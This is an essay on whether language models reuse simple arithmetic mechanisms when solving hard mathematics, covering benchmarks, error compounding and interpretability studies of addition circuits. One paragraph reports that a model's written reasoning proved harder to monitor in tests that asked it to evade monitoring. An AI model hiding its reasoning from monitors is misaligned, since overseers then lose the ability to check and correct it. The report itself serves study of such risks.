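# Do language models solve hard and easy mathematics with the same basic arithmetic?

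## What the question asks and the background it needs

Large language models are programs that continue a text piece by piece. Since 2021 the best of them have gone from failing grade-school arithmetic problems to producing new results in research mathematics. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain such abilities by finding the parts inside a trained model that produce them. Arithmetic suits this work because every sum has one right answer. Some findings suggest that a model adds numbers with a small, identifiable set of internal parts. It is less clear whether the model uses the same parts when an addition comes up in the middle of a hard problem.

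A language model can be given the sum 20 + 80 + 160 directly, followed by an equals sign. The same sum can arise in a school problem that asks how many sheep three cities have together, if Seattle has 20, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. It can also arise in a competition algebra problem that asks for the coefficient of x³ in (1 + x)⁶ + (1 + 2x)⁵ + (1 + 2x)⁶. By the binomial theorem, the three terms contribute 20, 10 × 8 = 80 and 20 × 8 = 160, so the last line of the solution is 20 + 80 + 160 = 260.

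Someone who has learnt to add would probably say that the last line is the same task each time. This needs checking for a language model, because nobody programmed it to add. Training adjusted billions of numbers until the model predicted text well, and the three settings look very different as text. Training could have produced one mechanism for all three, or several that each give 260.

Unlike the bare sum, the sheep problem also requires the model to work out which operations to apply to which quantities before it adds anything. This step is called formulation, and carrying out the operations to get a number is called calculation. The idea of shared machinery is about calculation, but hard problems mix the two, and much of the experimental effort goes into separating them.

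A related, older dispute is about whether language models calculate at all. Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* that models do not, and that what looks like multiplication is a collection of shortcuts from a few input digits to one output digit. Even if this is right, the question about hard problems remains open, because a model could use the same shortcuts in easy and hard mathematics or different ones in each.

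### How a transformer produces a token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that first cuts its input into tokens, which can be words, parts of words, punctuation marks or numbers. In Meta's open Llama-3 models, every whole number from 0 to 999 is one token, so the model takes in 160 as one token and can output 260 in one prediction. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, chose these models for that reason. Other models split numbers into digits and need three predictions to output 260.

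For each token, the network looks up a vector, which is a list of numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. The stream then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it, so later layers can still use what earlier layers added unless some layer cancels it. Llama-3-8B, the version with eight billion adjustable parameters, has 32 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers.

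A layer has two kinds of component. One kind, the attention head, is the only part of the network that moves information from one position to another. In "20 + 80 + 160 =", the stream at the equals sign starts with little more than the fact that there is an equals sign. A head at that position assigns a weight to each earlier position, takes a weighted average of what it reads there, and adds the result to the stream. This is how the 20, the 80 and the 160 can reach the position where the answer has to appear.

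The rest of the layer is a feed-forward block, or MLP, which processes each position separately. In Llama-3-8B, each block consists of 14,336 neurons. Naganna and colleagues describe a neuron by two vectors, a key k and a value v. If x is the vector arriving from the residual stream, the neuron's activation is h = σ(x · k), where σ is a fixed nonlinear function, and the neuron adds h times v to the stream. The block's output is the sum of these contributions. (Llama's blocks also multiply by a gating term, which this formula omits.) So k determines which inputs activate the neuron, and v determines what it adds to the stream. A neuron might activate when the result of an addition lies between 250 and 270, and add a vector that makes number tokens in that range more likely. Several accounts of addition disagree about whether such neurons together perform the whole calculation.

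After the last layer, the network uses the vector at the final position to give every token in its vocabulary (about 128,000 for Llama-3) a score, called a logit. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities, and the program picks a likely token, which is 260 if the calculation was correct.

A circuit is a small set of a model's parts, or of connections between them, that accounts for a particular behaviour. Naganna and colleagues searched for the arithmetic circuit in the upper half of Llama-3-8B, from layer 16 upwards, because the answer first becomes readable at the final position around layer 16.

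### How chain of thought divides the work

All of this happens once for each token, and the number of layers doesn't grow when the problem gets harder. A model that must answer the sheep problem immediately has a single pass to work out how the numbers of sheep are related, multiply twice and add three numbers.

Chain of thought relaxes this limit. The model writes intermediate steps before its answer, which splits the problem into many short predictions, most of them about words and a few about numbers. Each token it produces joins the text that it reads for the next prediction. For example, it might write that Charleston has 4 × 20 = 80 sheep. The 80 is now a token in the text, and an attention head can retrieve it when the model has to complete 2 × 80. Once the model has written 20 + 80 + 160 =, the remaining task looks much like the bare sum.

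It is plausible that language models reuse basic arithmetic in hard mathematics, because a long solution contains many short lines that resemble simple exercises. But this resemblance is weak evidence that the model does the same computation internally. A final answer such as 260 in a competition solution may come after thousands of tokens of algebra, and the model may have arrived at the number before it wrote the line that seems to derive it.

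How a problem is divided into steps also matters. Deng and colleagues treat different chains of thought as different decompositions of the same problem and measure the uncertainty (information-theoretic entropy) of each step's output. The decomposition with the lowest total entropy performed best.

Stronger models may also write down fewer of their steps. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 launch post for its flagship model, reports that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's in tests that asked the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI attributes this partly to the model's "ability to solve problems with fewer written steps". When a step no longer appears in the text, either the model no longer needs it or the model does it within a single pass, and one can't tell which from the text alone.

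### The rungs of difficulty

Researchers compare models on fixed sets of problems, called benchmarks, which range roughly from school arithmetic to research mathematics. The easiest one discussed here is GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. The sheep problem comes from it. Most of its questions take between two and eight elementary steps. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reports that OpenAI's model scored 55 percent on the first attempt, compared with 60 percent for children between nine and twelve, and that the researchers were delighted. By 2023 the company's top model passed easily.

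The next dataset, MATH, contains 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions. The problem above about the coefficient of x³ is at about this level. Solving it takes a theorem and some algebra, and the numbers stay small.

Neither set is much use any more for ranking the best models. According to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), both were already failing to distinguish the best models when a harder benchmark appeared in November 2024. This is called saturation, when models get so many answers right that the remaining differences carry little information. The results tables in OpenAI's launch post for Astra include neither GSM8K nor MATH.

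Olympiad problems require proofs. The first problem of the first International Mathematical Olympiad, in 1959, was to show that the fraction (21n + 4)/(14n + 3) is in lowest terms for every natural number n. Any common divisor of the top and bottom must also divide 3(14n + 3) − 2(21n + 4), which equals 1. A child can check this arithmetic, but finding the multipliers 3 and 2 takes insight. Modern olympiad problems take far more insight, often with no more arithmetic. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that one of its models had solved five of the six problems at that year's olympiad, enough for a gold medal.

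The hardest problems considered here come from FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI. More than 60 mathematicians wrote its original 300 problems, which are split into three tiers. 量子位 compares these tiers to hard undergraduate and olympiad questions, advanced graduate work, and exploratory problems from early in a doctorate. Leading models at first solved under 2 percent of the problems. In July 2025 Epoch added Tier 4, a set of 50 problems. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of them, each spending some weeks on a piece of research and condensing the result into a question whose answer can be checked automatically. The best score on Tier 4 at launch was about 5 percent.

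Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records an update to the benchmark on 12 June 2026 that addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems and left 43 in Tier 4, two of them public. On the corrected version, OpenAI reports scores of 97.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra, 83.0 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 87.8 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. 量子位 gives Claude Fable 5 90.2 percent, a difference of one problem. In September 2026 Astra solved the only Tier 4 problem that no model had yet solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

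Two features of FrontierMath limit what we can learn about arithmetic from its scores. First, its tiers rank problems by how hard people find them, which may not match how hard they are for models. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 87 percent on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88 percent on Tier 4. The second, more serious limit is that Epoch AI lets the model run Python code while it works, and the instructions illustrate the tool with 5 × 12. A model that does its multiplications in Python can score well even if its own arithmetic is poor. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that earlier models looked for numerical shortcuts when they tried it, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own.

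Problems beyond this rung have no answer keys. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* presents 68 problems that were still open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove them within a fixed budget, in a formal language that a computer can check. Astra has solved two of them, by 量子位's count. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, of 6 October 2026, accompanies a broad release of an internal model's results on open problems.

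### Why the answer matters

If a model uses the same mechanism for hard problems as for easy sums, its score on easy sums should help predict how it does on hard problems. Suppose a model gets each calculation right with probability p, and a solution contains n calculations. If errors are independent and go uncorrected, the chance that every calculation is right is pⁿ. For fifty calculations, that is about 61 percent when p is 0.99 and about 95 percent when p is 0.999. Two models that look equally good on an arithmetic test could therefore differ a lot on long problems. This inference holds only if the long solution uses the same mechanism that the test measured, and it is weaker if the model checks its work or uses a calculator. It also doesn't apply to problems like the one from 1959, where a model that fails is unlikely to fail because of the arithmetic.

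The answer also matters for repairing errors. Engineers who found the neurons responsible for a recurring slip in addition could try to correct them. The correction would carry over to every word problem and proof that uses that addition if the machinery is shared, but would improve only bare sums if it is separate. Sometimes the calculation is correct and the error lies elsewhere. A model that misreads a word problem and takes Toulouse to have twice as many sheep as Seattle will correctly add 20 + 80 + 40 to get 140, but its answer to the problem will be wrong. Naganna and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models did markedly worse when a problem's wording changed but the underlying computation did not. Such a drop could come from formulation, calculation or both, and the repair depends on which.

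Model size also limits the evidence. Researchers need a model's parameters to look inside it, and most of the internal evidence comes from open models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, doing elementary arithmetic on whole numbers. Naganna and colleagues studied Llama models with one, three and eight billion parameters, and searched for the circuit using only prompts that the models had answered correctly. The systems that score highest on FrontierMath are much stronger and mostly closed to outsiders. If a mechanism appeared at every size and level of difficulty examined so far, it would be reasonable to guess that the larger models use it too, but they might not, because a larger network has room to learn special-purpose mechanisms that a small one doesn't.

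Most of the evidence comes from four methods. Error analysis sorts wrong answers by the step that went wrong, so a slip in addition counts separately from a misread problem. It needs only the text the model writes, so it is the only one of the four that works on a closed model. Probing trains a simple classifier on a model's internal activations to see whether they encode some quantity, such as the subtotal 100 on the way to 260. Ablation removes a part of the model, or replaces its activation with zero or an average, and measures what the model then gets wrong. Circuit comparison finds the set of parts the model uses for each of two tasks and measures how much the sets overlap.

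## Stating the claim so that evidence can decide it

The claim that language models do hard mathematics with basic arithmetic can mean at least three things. The reuse claim is that a model uses the same internal parts for calculation whether the calculation stands alone or comes up in the middle of a proof. The bottleneck claim is that models fail on hard problems mostly because they calculate wrongly. The reduction claim is that solving hard problems takes only calculations that use the results of earlier ones.

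Each of these claims needs its own evidence, because one can be true when another is false. A model that uses a single mechanism for addition everywhere can still fail by adding the wrong numbers correctly, as in the misread sheep problem. If most of its failures are like this, the reuse claim is true and the bottleneck claim is false. Another model might plan its solutions almost perfectly but often make mistakes in multiplication. Then the bottleneck claim is true, but the reduction claim is false, because the solutions also needed planning. If that model also has one mechanism for bare products and a worse one for products inside algebra, the reuse claim is false too.

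Whether evidence can decide the claim also depends on how "primitive" is defined. *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (Momennejad and Raileanu, 2026) defines a primitive as a minimal unit of computation or representation "that can be reused across contexts". Under that definition, a mechanism that adds numbers only in bare sums isn't a primitive, and the claim that primitives are reused is true by definition. Here, an arithmetic primitive is a minimal calculation, such as adding two numbers, that a model carries out with an identifiable set of internal parts. Experiments can then test whether the model uses those parts elsewhere.

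The table gives what each method should find if a claim is true.

| Method | Reuse claim | Bottleneck claim | Reduction claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error analysis | For numbers of the same size, slips follow the same pattern in bare sums and in hard problems | The first error in most failed solutions is a calculation, and correcting it usually rescues the answer | Every failed solution contains a wrong calculation or feeds a wrong number into one |
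| Probing | A probe trained on bare sums can also read subtotals inside hard problems | In most failed solutions, the activations encode the right quantities and operation but the wrong result | The activations that matter for the solution encode only quantities and operations |
| Ablation | Removing the parts that bare sums depend on damages the same sums inside hard problems | No clear prediction, because ablation causes new failures and doesn't explain existing ones | Removing those parts ruins every hard solution, including proofs without numbers |
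| Circuit comparison | Where the model produces the result, the circuits overlap far more than those of unrelated tasks | No prediction | The circuit for a whole solution consists of calculating parts and the heads that move numbers between them |

Error analysis can support or undermine the bottleneck claim even for a closed model, but it can't settle the reuse claim, because two separate mechanisms could make the same errors. Settling the reuse claim requires internal evidence, which comes mostly from the smaller open models. Ablation also needs a control, because removing enough of any model makes it fail at everything. The damage counts as evidence for reuse only if the model can still do tasks that don't involve calculation.

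### Mathematics without calculation

Some mathematics contains no calculation, contrary to the assumption behind the reduction claim. A proof about the game Chomp is an example. Two players share a rectangular chocolate bar divided into squares, and the bottom-left square is poisoned. On each turn, a player picks a remaining square and eats it, along with every square that is neither lower nor further left. Whoever eats the poisoned square loses. The proof shows that the first player can always win unless the bar consists of only the poisoned square.

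The game has to end and can't be drawn, so one of the players must have a winning strategy. Suppose it is the second player, and the first player opens by eating just the top-right corner. The second player then has a winning reply, some square X. Picking X would have removed the corner anyway, so the bar now looks exactly as it would if the first player had opened with X. The first player could therefore have reached this winning position on the first move, which contradicts the assumption.

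This argument involves no adding, multiplying or counting. It proves that a winning first move exists without identifying one. This doesn't contradict the reuse claim, which only concerns problems that need calculation. But the reduction claim fails for this problem, and the bottleneck claim can't be true of a benchmark that contains only proofs like this one. Anyone making the bottleneck claim therefore has to specify which problems it covers.

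One could try to rescue the premise with a method for turning proofs into numbers that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The method gives each symbol of a formal language a code, say 1 for "0" and 2 for "=", so the formula 0 = 0 has the codes 1, 2, 1. Using these codes as exponents of successive primes gives a single number, 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90, and factorising 90 recovers the formula. A proof is a sequence of formulas, so the same method gives it a number too, and checking the proof amounts to checking arithmetical relations between numbers. In this sense, the Chomp proof is also arithmetic.

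However, this doesn't explain how a model finds or writes the proof. The same method can turn a recipe into a number, but that doesn't make cooking a form of calculation. A model never has to handle the code numbers, which would be far too large to write out for a proof of any length. A transformer does multiply and add activations to produce every token, but this is equally uninformative, because it does the same when writing a poem. The three claims are about arithmetic on the numbers in the problem. Whether a model could still write the Chomp proof after losing the parts that compute 20 + 80 + 160 is an empirical question, and Gödel's coding gives no reason to expect either answer.

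A broad definition of composition can also make the reduction claim trivial. Momennejad and Raileanu start from a set of primitives P and a set of composition operators C, and call everything one can build from them the closure, L(P, C). Their examples of primitives include retrieval and verification, which aren't calculations in the sense used here. If C only allows the output of one calculation to become the input of another, the closure of a few calculations covers the arithmetic of the sheep problem but not the Chomp proof. If C also includes branching and unlimited repetition, then adding one, subtracting one and testing for zero are enough to build any computer program. The claim is then true, but because of the operators in C rather than the choice of calculations.

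### Four axes of difficulty

A problem can be harder because it has larger numbers, more steps, less direct wording, or more advanced mathematical content. The product 4,817 × 9,356 is harder than 4 × 20 because its numbers are larger. The sheep problem is harder than 20 + 80 + 160 because of its wording and extra steps. The problem about the coefficient of x³ ends in the same sum, but its content is more advanced because the solver has to know the binomial theorem.

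A result on one of these axes doesn't carry over to another, because they put different demands on the model. Larger numbers change the calculation. In Llama-3, a number above 999 takes several tokens, and the mechanism that handles a small sum may not be enough for a large one. With more steps, each calculation can stay as easy as before, but the model has to find the right earlier results in a longer text. A change of wording affects how the model formulates the problem, but can leave the calculation unchanged. More advanced content can change which operations the problem needs, or remove the need for any. Finding the same addition circuit under two wordings is therefore little evidence about whether it also adds eight-digit numbers.

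Existing benchmarks mix different kinds of difficulty. In *What Makes Something Hard(er)?*, Cui, Debelak and colleagues (2026) estimated the difficulty of 1,319 GSM8K problems from the answers of 5,000 language models. They then had a language model propose features that distinguish hard problems from easy ones, and tested them on problems it hadn't seen. About half of the problems required keeping track of intermediate results over several steps, and these were about 1.5 units harder than the rest. On the logistic scale they used, a model with an even chance of solving one problem has about an 18 percent chance of solving a problem 1.5 units harder. Problems that required deriving a rate or percentage, and not just applying one, were about 2 units harder. None of the top five features concerned the size of the numbers, but GSM8K's numbers are mostly small, so the dataset is a poor test of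 whether larger numbers make problems harder.

One of the five features, a flawed reference answer, applied to only 1 percent of the problems but had the largest effect, 3.7 units. In an error analysis, these problems would show up as model failures.

Comparing existing problems can't isolate the effect of one feature, because the problems differ in other ways too. So Cui and colleagues also edited problems one feature at a time. For example, they added a fourth kind of clothing to a shopping problem that had three, which makes the solution longer without making the numbers much larger. Among models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, edits meant to make GSM8K problems harder lowered mean accuracy from 45 to 30 percent, and edits meant to make them easier raised it from 26 to 58 percent. These averages pool many features, so we can't tell from them how much of the change came from the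 number of steps, but editing one feature at a time is the right way to separate the axes.

### What compounding errors can explain

We can quantify the bottleneck claim with pⁿ, the probability that n calculations are all correct if each is correct with probability p and errors are independent and go uncorrected. When p = 0.99, this probability is 0.904 for 10 calculations and 0.605 for 50.

Suppose a model with this accuracy on bare sums solves only 20 percent of problems that need 50 calculations. Calculation errors alone would lower its success rate to 60.5 percent, which leaves a factor of 0.20 / 0.605 = 0.33 unexplained. If the rest of the estimate is right, the model would solve only a third of these problems even with a perfect calculator. On a logarithmic scale, calculation accounts for 31 percent of the loss, so the bottleneck claim would be false in this case.

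The conclusion is sensitive to p. If the accuracy of each calculation inside the long solutions were 0.968 instead of 0.99, calculation errors alone would reduce the success rate to 0.20. Researchers therefore need to measure p inside the long solutions, not only on bare sums. A lower value there would support the bottleneck claim, but it wouldn't refute reuse, because the same parts might work less well with worse inputs. The measurement also has to be precise. A score of 0.99 on 1,000 sums has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.984 to 0.996, which implies a success rate anywhere from 0.45 to 0.82 over 50 steps.

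In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) state the two assumptions explicitly and derive that a model with per-step accuracy p can complete ln(s) / ln(p) steps with a success rate s. For a success rate of one half, that is about 69 steps when p is 0.99 and 693 when p is 0.999. They then tested whether real models behave this way by giving each one a dictionary that paired common words with whole numbers between −99 and 99, naming one word per turn, and asking for the running total. The task required no planning, and its difficulty lay almost entirely in the number of steps.

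All but the smallest models got nearly every first step right. But without intermediate reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of completing 15 turns without an error. A constant accuracy of 0.99 per turn would have given it an 86 percent chance. Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, partly because the text got longer and partly because of the model's own mistakes. When the researchers inserted more wrong totals into the history, later turns became less accurate. This is evidence that errors on different turns are not independent. It is weaker evidence that calculation is the bottleneck, because each step combined looking up a number with adding it, and models did much better on either operation alone.

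*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports a similar dependence. In the reasoning traces it analyses, the model lost track of the state in 3.1 percent of steps that followed a correct step and 8.9 percent of steps that followed an error. This dependence barely affects the chance of a flawless run, because such a run contains no earlier errors. Only the 3.1 percent rate matters, so the chance of 50 flawless steps is 0.969⁵⁰, or about 0.21. For a given average error rate, clustering makes flawless runs slightly more likely, because the errors are concentrated in fewer solutions.

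Plotting the logarithm of accuracy against the number of steps gives a rough check for independence, because the plot is a straight line if errors are independent and p is constant. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a drop steeper than exponential on repetitive tasks, usually starting at lengths of about 10 to 300, and models it by letting errors at different positions influence one another. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) argues that accuracy over long outputs often falls more slowly than an exponential, because only about 5 to 10 percent of tokens depend on distant context. This is a reason to let n count calculations rather than tokens.

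A slower decline can also come from differences between problems. If p is 1 for half of them and 0.98 for the other half, the average is still 0.99, but the success rate at 50 steps is 0.68 instead of 0.605. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, found signs of such differences in arithmetic. They gave reasoning models 32 attempts at each of a set of additions and multiplications with up to ten digits. Models with similar accuracy on the first attempt could differ a lot in how many problems they solved at least once. Some failures are therefore occasional, while others recur on every attempt at the same problem.

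Self-correction breaks the compounding model more directly. If a model detects and repairs a fraction c of its errors, its effective accuracy per step is p + (1 − p)c. With p = 0.99 and c = 0.5, this is 0.995, and success at 50 steps rises from 0.605 to 0.778. Liu and colleagues work out a stricter version in which the system checks every step and retries after a rejection. For N steps, the chance that every retained result is correct is at least [(1 − ρᴿ)(1 − α)]ᴺ, where ρ is the highest chance that the check rejects an attempt, R is the number of attempts allowed per step, and α is the highest chance that an accepted result is wrong. In their hypothetical example, with 100 steps, 12 attempts, ρ = 0.5 and α = 0.0002, this bound is over 0.956, even though half of all attempts are rejected. Extra attempts reduce ρᴿ but not α. The system's ability to recognise wrong results therefore limits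 its accuracy, and a test of bare sums doesn't measure that ability.

It is not clear how often models correct their own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues found that models which reason at length before answering were not affected by earlier mistakes in the running total. But *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) reports that the final accuracy of a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model was on average 40 percent lower when its first reasoning step was wrong, and argues that the ability of such models to correct themselves has been overstated. Wrong first steps are more common on hard problems, which could explain part of the difference, but accuracy was also 33 percent lower among easier problems.

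Planting errors avoids this problem, because the researchers decide which solutions contain them. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), another model alters the first 100 tokens of a solution, for instance by changing 1.5 to 15, and the original model then finishes it. The researchers estimate how many errors the model repairs by comparing its success rate with that of undisturbed runs. *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025) plants calculation errors, such as flipped signs, separately from reasoning errors. This is useful for the bottleneck claim, because a model may be better at catching one kind than the other.

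### A precedent from brain imaging

Neuroscientists have asked a similar question about people. Amalric and Dehaene (2016), in *Origins of the brain networks for advanced mathematics in expert mathematicians*, scanned 15 professional mathematicians and 15 humanities specialists with functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen as a proxy for neural activity. Participants heard each statement, thought for four seconds, and judged whether it was true, false or meaningless. Seventy-two statements covered algebra, analysis, topology and geometry, and 18 covered general knowledge. One mathematical statement was "A finite left-invariant measure over a compact group is bi-invariant." The statements avoided direct mention of numbers.

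In the mathematicians, all four fields activated the same regions on both sides of the brain, in the intraparietal sulci, the inferior temporal lobes and the prefrontal cortex. Simple subtractions such as 7 − 2 activated parietal and temporal areas that lay entirely within the regions for advanced mathematics. The classical language areas played almost no part. Difficulty doesn't seem to explain the result, because easy mathematical statements activated the mathematical regions more than difficult general-knowledge statements did.

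Amalric and Dehaene (2019), in *A distinct cortical network for mathematical knowledge in the human brain*, repeated the experiment on 14 mathematicians with much simpler statements, including formulas they knew by heart. The parietal and temporal regions were active whether the mathematicians remembered the answer, calculated it or pictured it. Words such as "some" and "not" in non-mathematical sentences didn't activate these regions, so elementary logic alone doesn't explain the activity. The prefrontal activity was weaker in one of the two experiments and disappeared in the other, and the researchers suggest that people need it when they actively manipulate concepts.

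This looks like strong support for reuse in people, but the measurements are coarse. Each measured volume was a 1.5-millimetre cube containing a very large number of neurons, so separate circuits could lie within the same cube. The scans also show only which areas were active, not what would happen to higher mathematics if those areas stopped working. Amalric and Dehaene caution that number need not be the main foundation of higher mathematics and that the regions are not specific to mathematics, since other demanding tasks also activate them. *The componential nature of arithmetical cognition*, a review of research on arithmetic, describes partly different patterns of activity for computation and for arithmetical principles, so even elementary arithmetic may not depend on a single mechanism.

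The direction of influence is also uncertain. In Scientific American's *How Does a Mathematician's Brain Differ from That of a Mere Mortal?*, the neuroscientist Daniel Ansari points out that learning arithmetic may lay the foundation for higher mathematics, or becoming a mathematician may change how a person does arithmetic. To find out, he suggests scanning people while they learn advanced mathematics.

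There is little reason to assume the result holds for language models. Infants and untrained monkeys already have brain circuits that respond to number, and mathematical education may build on them. A transformer starts with random parameters and learns arithmetic and topology from the same text. The experiment is more useful for designing tests of language models. Its mathematical statements contained almost no arithmetic, yet they activated brain areas that people use to subtract. If the parts of a model that add numbers were also active during the Chomp proof, which involves no calculation, they would probably be doing something more general than addition. An overlap between an easy sum and a hard problem would then be weak evidence of shared calculation. Circuit comparisons therefore need a proof of this kind as a control.

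## How language models do simple calculation

To test whether a model reuses its parts for addition in hard problems, researchers first need a description of those parts. There are several rival descriptions, which mostly agree on how the numbers in a sum reach the position where the answer has to appear but differ on what happens there. All are based on short sums of whole numbers, usually with answers below 1,000, which the model has to answer without writing any steps.

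### How the numbers reach the last token

*A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan, 2023) studies four open models, focusing on the six-billion-parameter GPT-J. It uses activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run of a model with the same component's activation from another run. For example, GPT-J might answer "How much is 12 plus 41?" in one run and "How much is 36 plus 59?" in another. The researchers then copy one component's output from the second run into the first. If this makes 95 more likely and 53 less likely, that component carries information the answer depends on.

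Three kinds of component had large effects in GPT-J: the first feed-forward block at the positions of the two numbers, attention layers 11 to 18 at the last position, and the feed-forward blocks around layer 20 at the last position. This suggests that attention carries the numbers to the end of the text and that the later feed-forward blocks work out the result there.

But a late block could also matter because it still holds the two numbers rather than their sum. To test this, the researchers patched between sums with the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. This should still have an effect if the patched component carries the numbers, but almost none if it carries only the result. When the results differed, the feed-forward blocks in the later half of GPT-J at the last position accounted for 40.2 percent of the total effect of all feed-forward blocks, measured on a logarithmic scale.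 When the results were the same, their share fell to 4.4 percent. The other models behaved similarly. The share was also low, at 8.7 percent, when GPT-J only had to retrieve a number from the text, so these blocks don't matter simply because the answer is a number.

In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) asked how little communication between positions Llama-3-8B needs to add three numbers, such as 12 + 80 + 45. After the first 15 layers, they replaced the vector at each position with its average over many sums that had the same token there but different numbers elsewhere. The vector for 80 could then reflect that 80 was part of a three-number addition, but not that the first number was 12. The last position could read from all the others during the next two layers, but only from itself and the start-of-text token in the remaining 15.

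This stripped-down model still solved 99.5 percent of the sums that the full model solved, a share that interpretability researchers call faithfulness. Llama-3-8B therefore doesn't need to work out 12 + 80 at an earlier position and add 45 later, because the last position can do the whole calculation, though the full model could still do some redundant work earlier. The model needs very few attention heads to transfer the numbers. The two transfer layers have 64 heads between them, and accuracy was still 95.5 percent after the researchers removed 59. Three of the remaining five each attended mainly to one of the three numbers.

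The same layout fitted other models less well. In GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, another open model, the transfer took seven or eight layers, and faithfulness on addition was only about 0.62 to 0.65. The stripped-down Llama-3-8B also failed almost completely when the sum was in a sentence about John's and Jane's cookies, although the full model answered such questions correctly 99.8 percent of the time. It isn't clear that the addition differs in such sentences, because the restrictions also prevent the early positions from exchanging the information needed to read the sentence, and the model may have failed before it began adding.

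### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (*Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, 2024) examined individual neurons in the late feed-forward blocks of GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B. They ranked neurons by how much patching each one changed the answer. Llama-3-8B kept most of its performance on an operation when they left about 200 neurons (1.5 percent) unchanged in each of 16 later layers, about 3,200 in total, and replaced the rest with their average activations. They compared the sets of neurons kept for different operations and found that, on average, the neurons shared by two sets made up 54 percent of the two sets combined (their Jaccard index).

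The researchers then plotted each neuron's activation against the two numbers in the sum. Many plots showed simple patterns, which they sorted into five families:

- Range neurons activate when one of the numbers or the result lies in an interval, such as results from 150 to 180.
- Modulo neurons activate when one of the numbers or the result leaves a certain remainder, such as 2 after division by 5.
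- Digit-pattern neurons activate when certain digits stand in certain places, such as a 6 in the tens place of the result.
- Identical-operand neurons activate when the two numbers are equal. In subtraction, some of these promote the answer 0.
- Multi-result neurons, which the researchers defined only for division, promote a few unrelated answers, such as 4, 5 and 7.

A neuron that responds to the result usually directly increases the probability of matching answers. A neuron that responds to only one of the numbers often adds information that later neurons can use.

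Such rules could give an exact answer to 36 + 59 with just four hypothetical neurons. One activates for results from 70 to 100, another for results from 90 to 120, another for multiples of 5, and another for odd results. Each adds one point to the score of every answer that fits its pattern. Only 95 fits all four, so it gets the highest score even though no single neuron computes it. Other numbers get at most three points, because 90 and 100 are even, 85 is outside the second range, and 93 isn't a multiple of 5.

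Ablation supports this account. When the researchers set all neurons for one heuristic to zero, accuracy on the sums that fitted the heuristic fell by an average of 29 points from 95 percent, a larger drop than on other sums. It didn't fall to zero, partly because the model also uses other heuristics for each sum. The researchers then used the numbers in each sum to predict which neurons the model would need for it. Removing these neurons lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of other heuristic neurons. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

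Sums that Llama-3-8B got wrong matched more heuristic neurons on average than sums it got right, so a shortage of heuristics doesn't explain the errors. But on the sums it got wrong, the matching neurons together gave slightly less support to the correct answer. Some neurons fail to activate for a sum that fits their pattern.

An automatic procedure assigned 91 percent of the important neurons to at least one heuristic. This figure is less impressive because the researchers defined the families of heuristics after looking at the plots, and counted a 60 percent overlap with the expected pattern as a match. The bag of heuristics also leaves part of the addition unexplained. For example, it doesn't explain how a neuron that activates when the sum is a multiple of 5 detects that property from 36 and 59.

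### Numbers as positions on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) offer a possible explanation of how language models add. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They could approximate the vector for a number a as a combination of a itself and the pairs cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each pair places the number on a circle, like a clock hand that makes one full turn every T numbers. The term a grows steadily and stretches each circle into a helix.

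In this form, a model can add numbers by adding angles:

| Numbers per turn (T) | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Sum of angles, without full turns | Property of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | ends in 95 |

The circle with T = 100 would be enough to give the last two digits of the sum if its angles were exact. But neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it, compared with 36° on the circle with T = 10, so the circles with smaller T help to tell 95 from 94 or 96. The linear term separates 95 from 195. The T = 100 circle adds the whole numbers, not only their tens digits, so there is no separate step for carrying the 1 into the tens.

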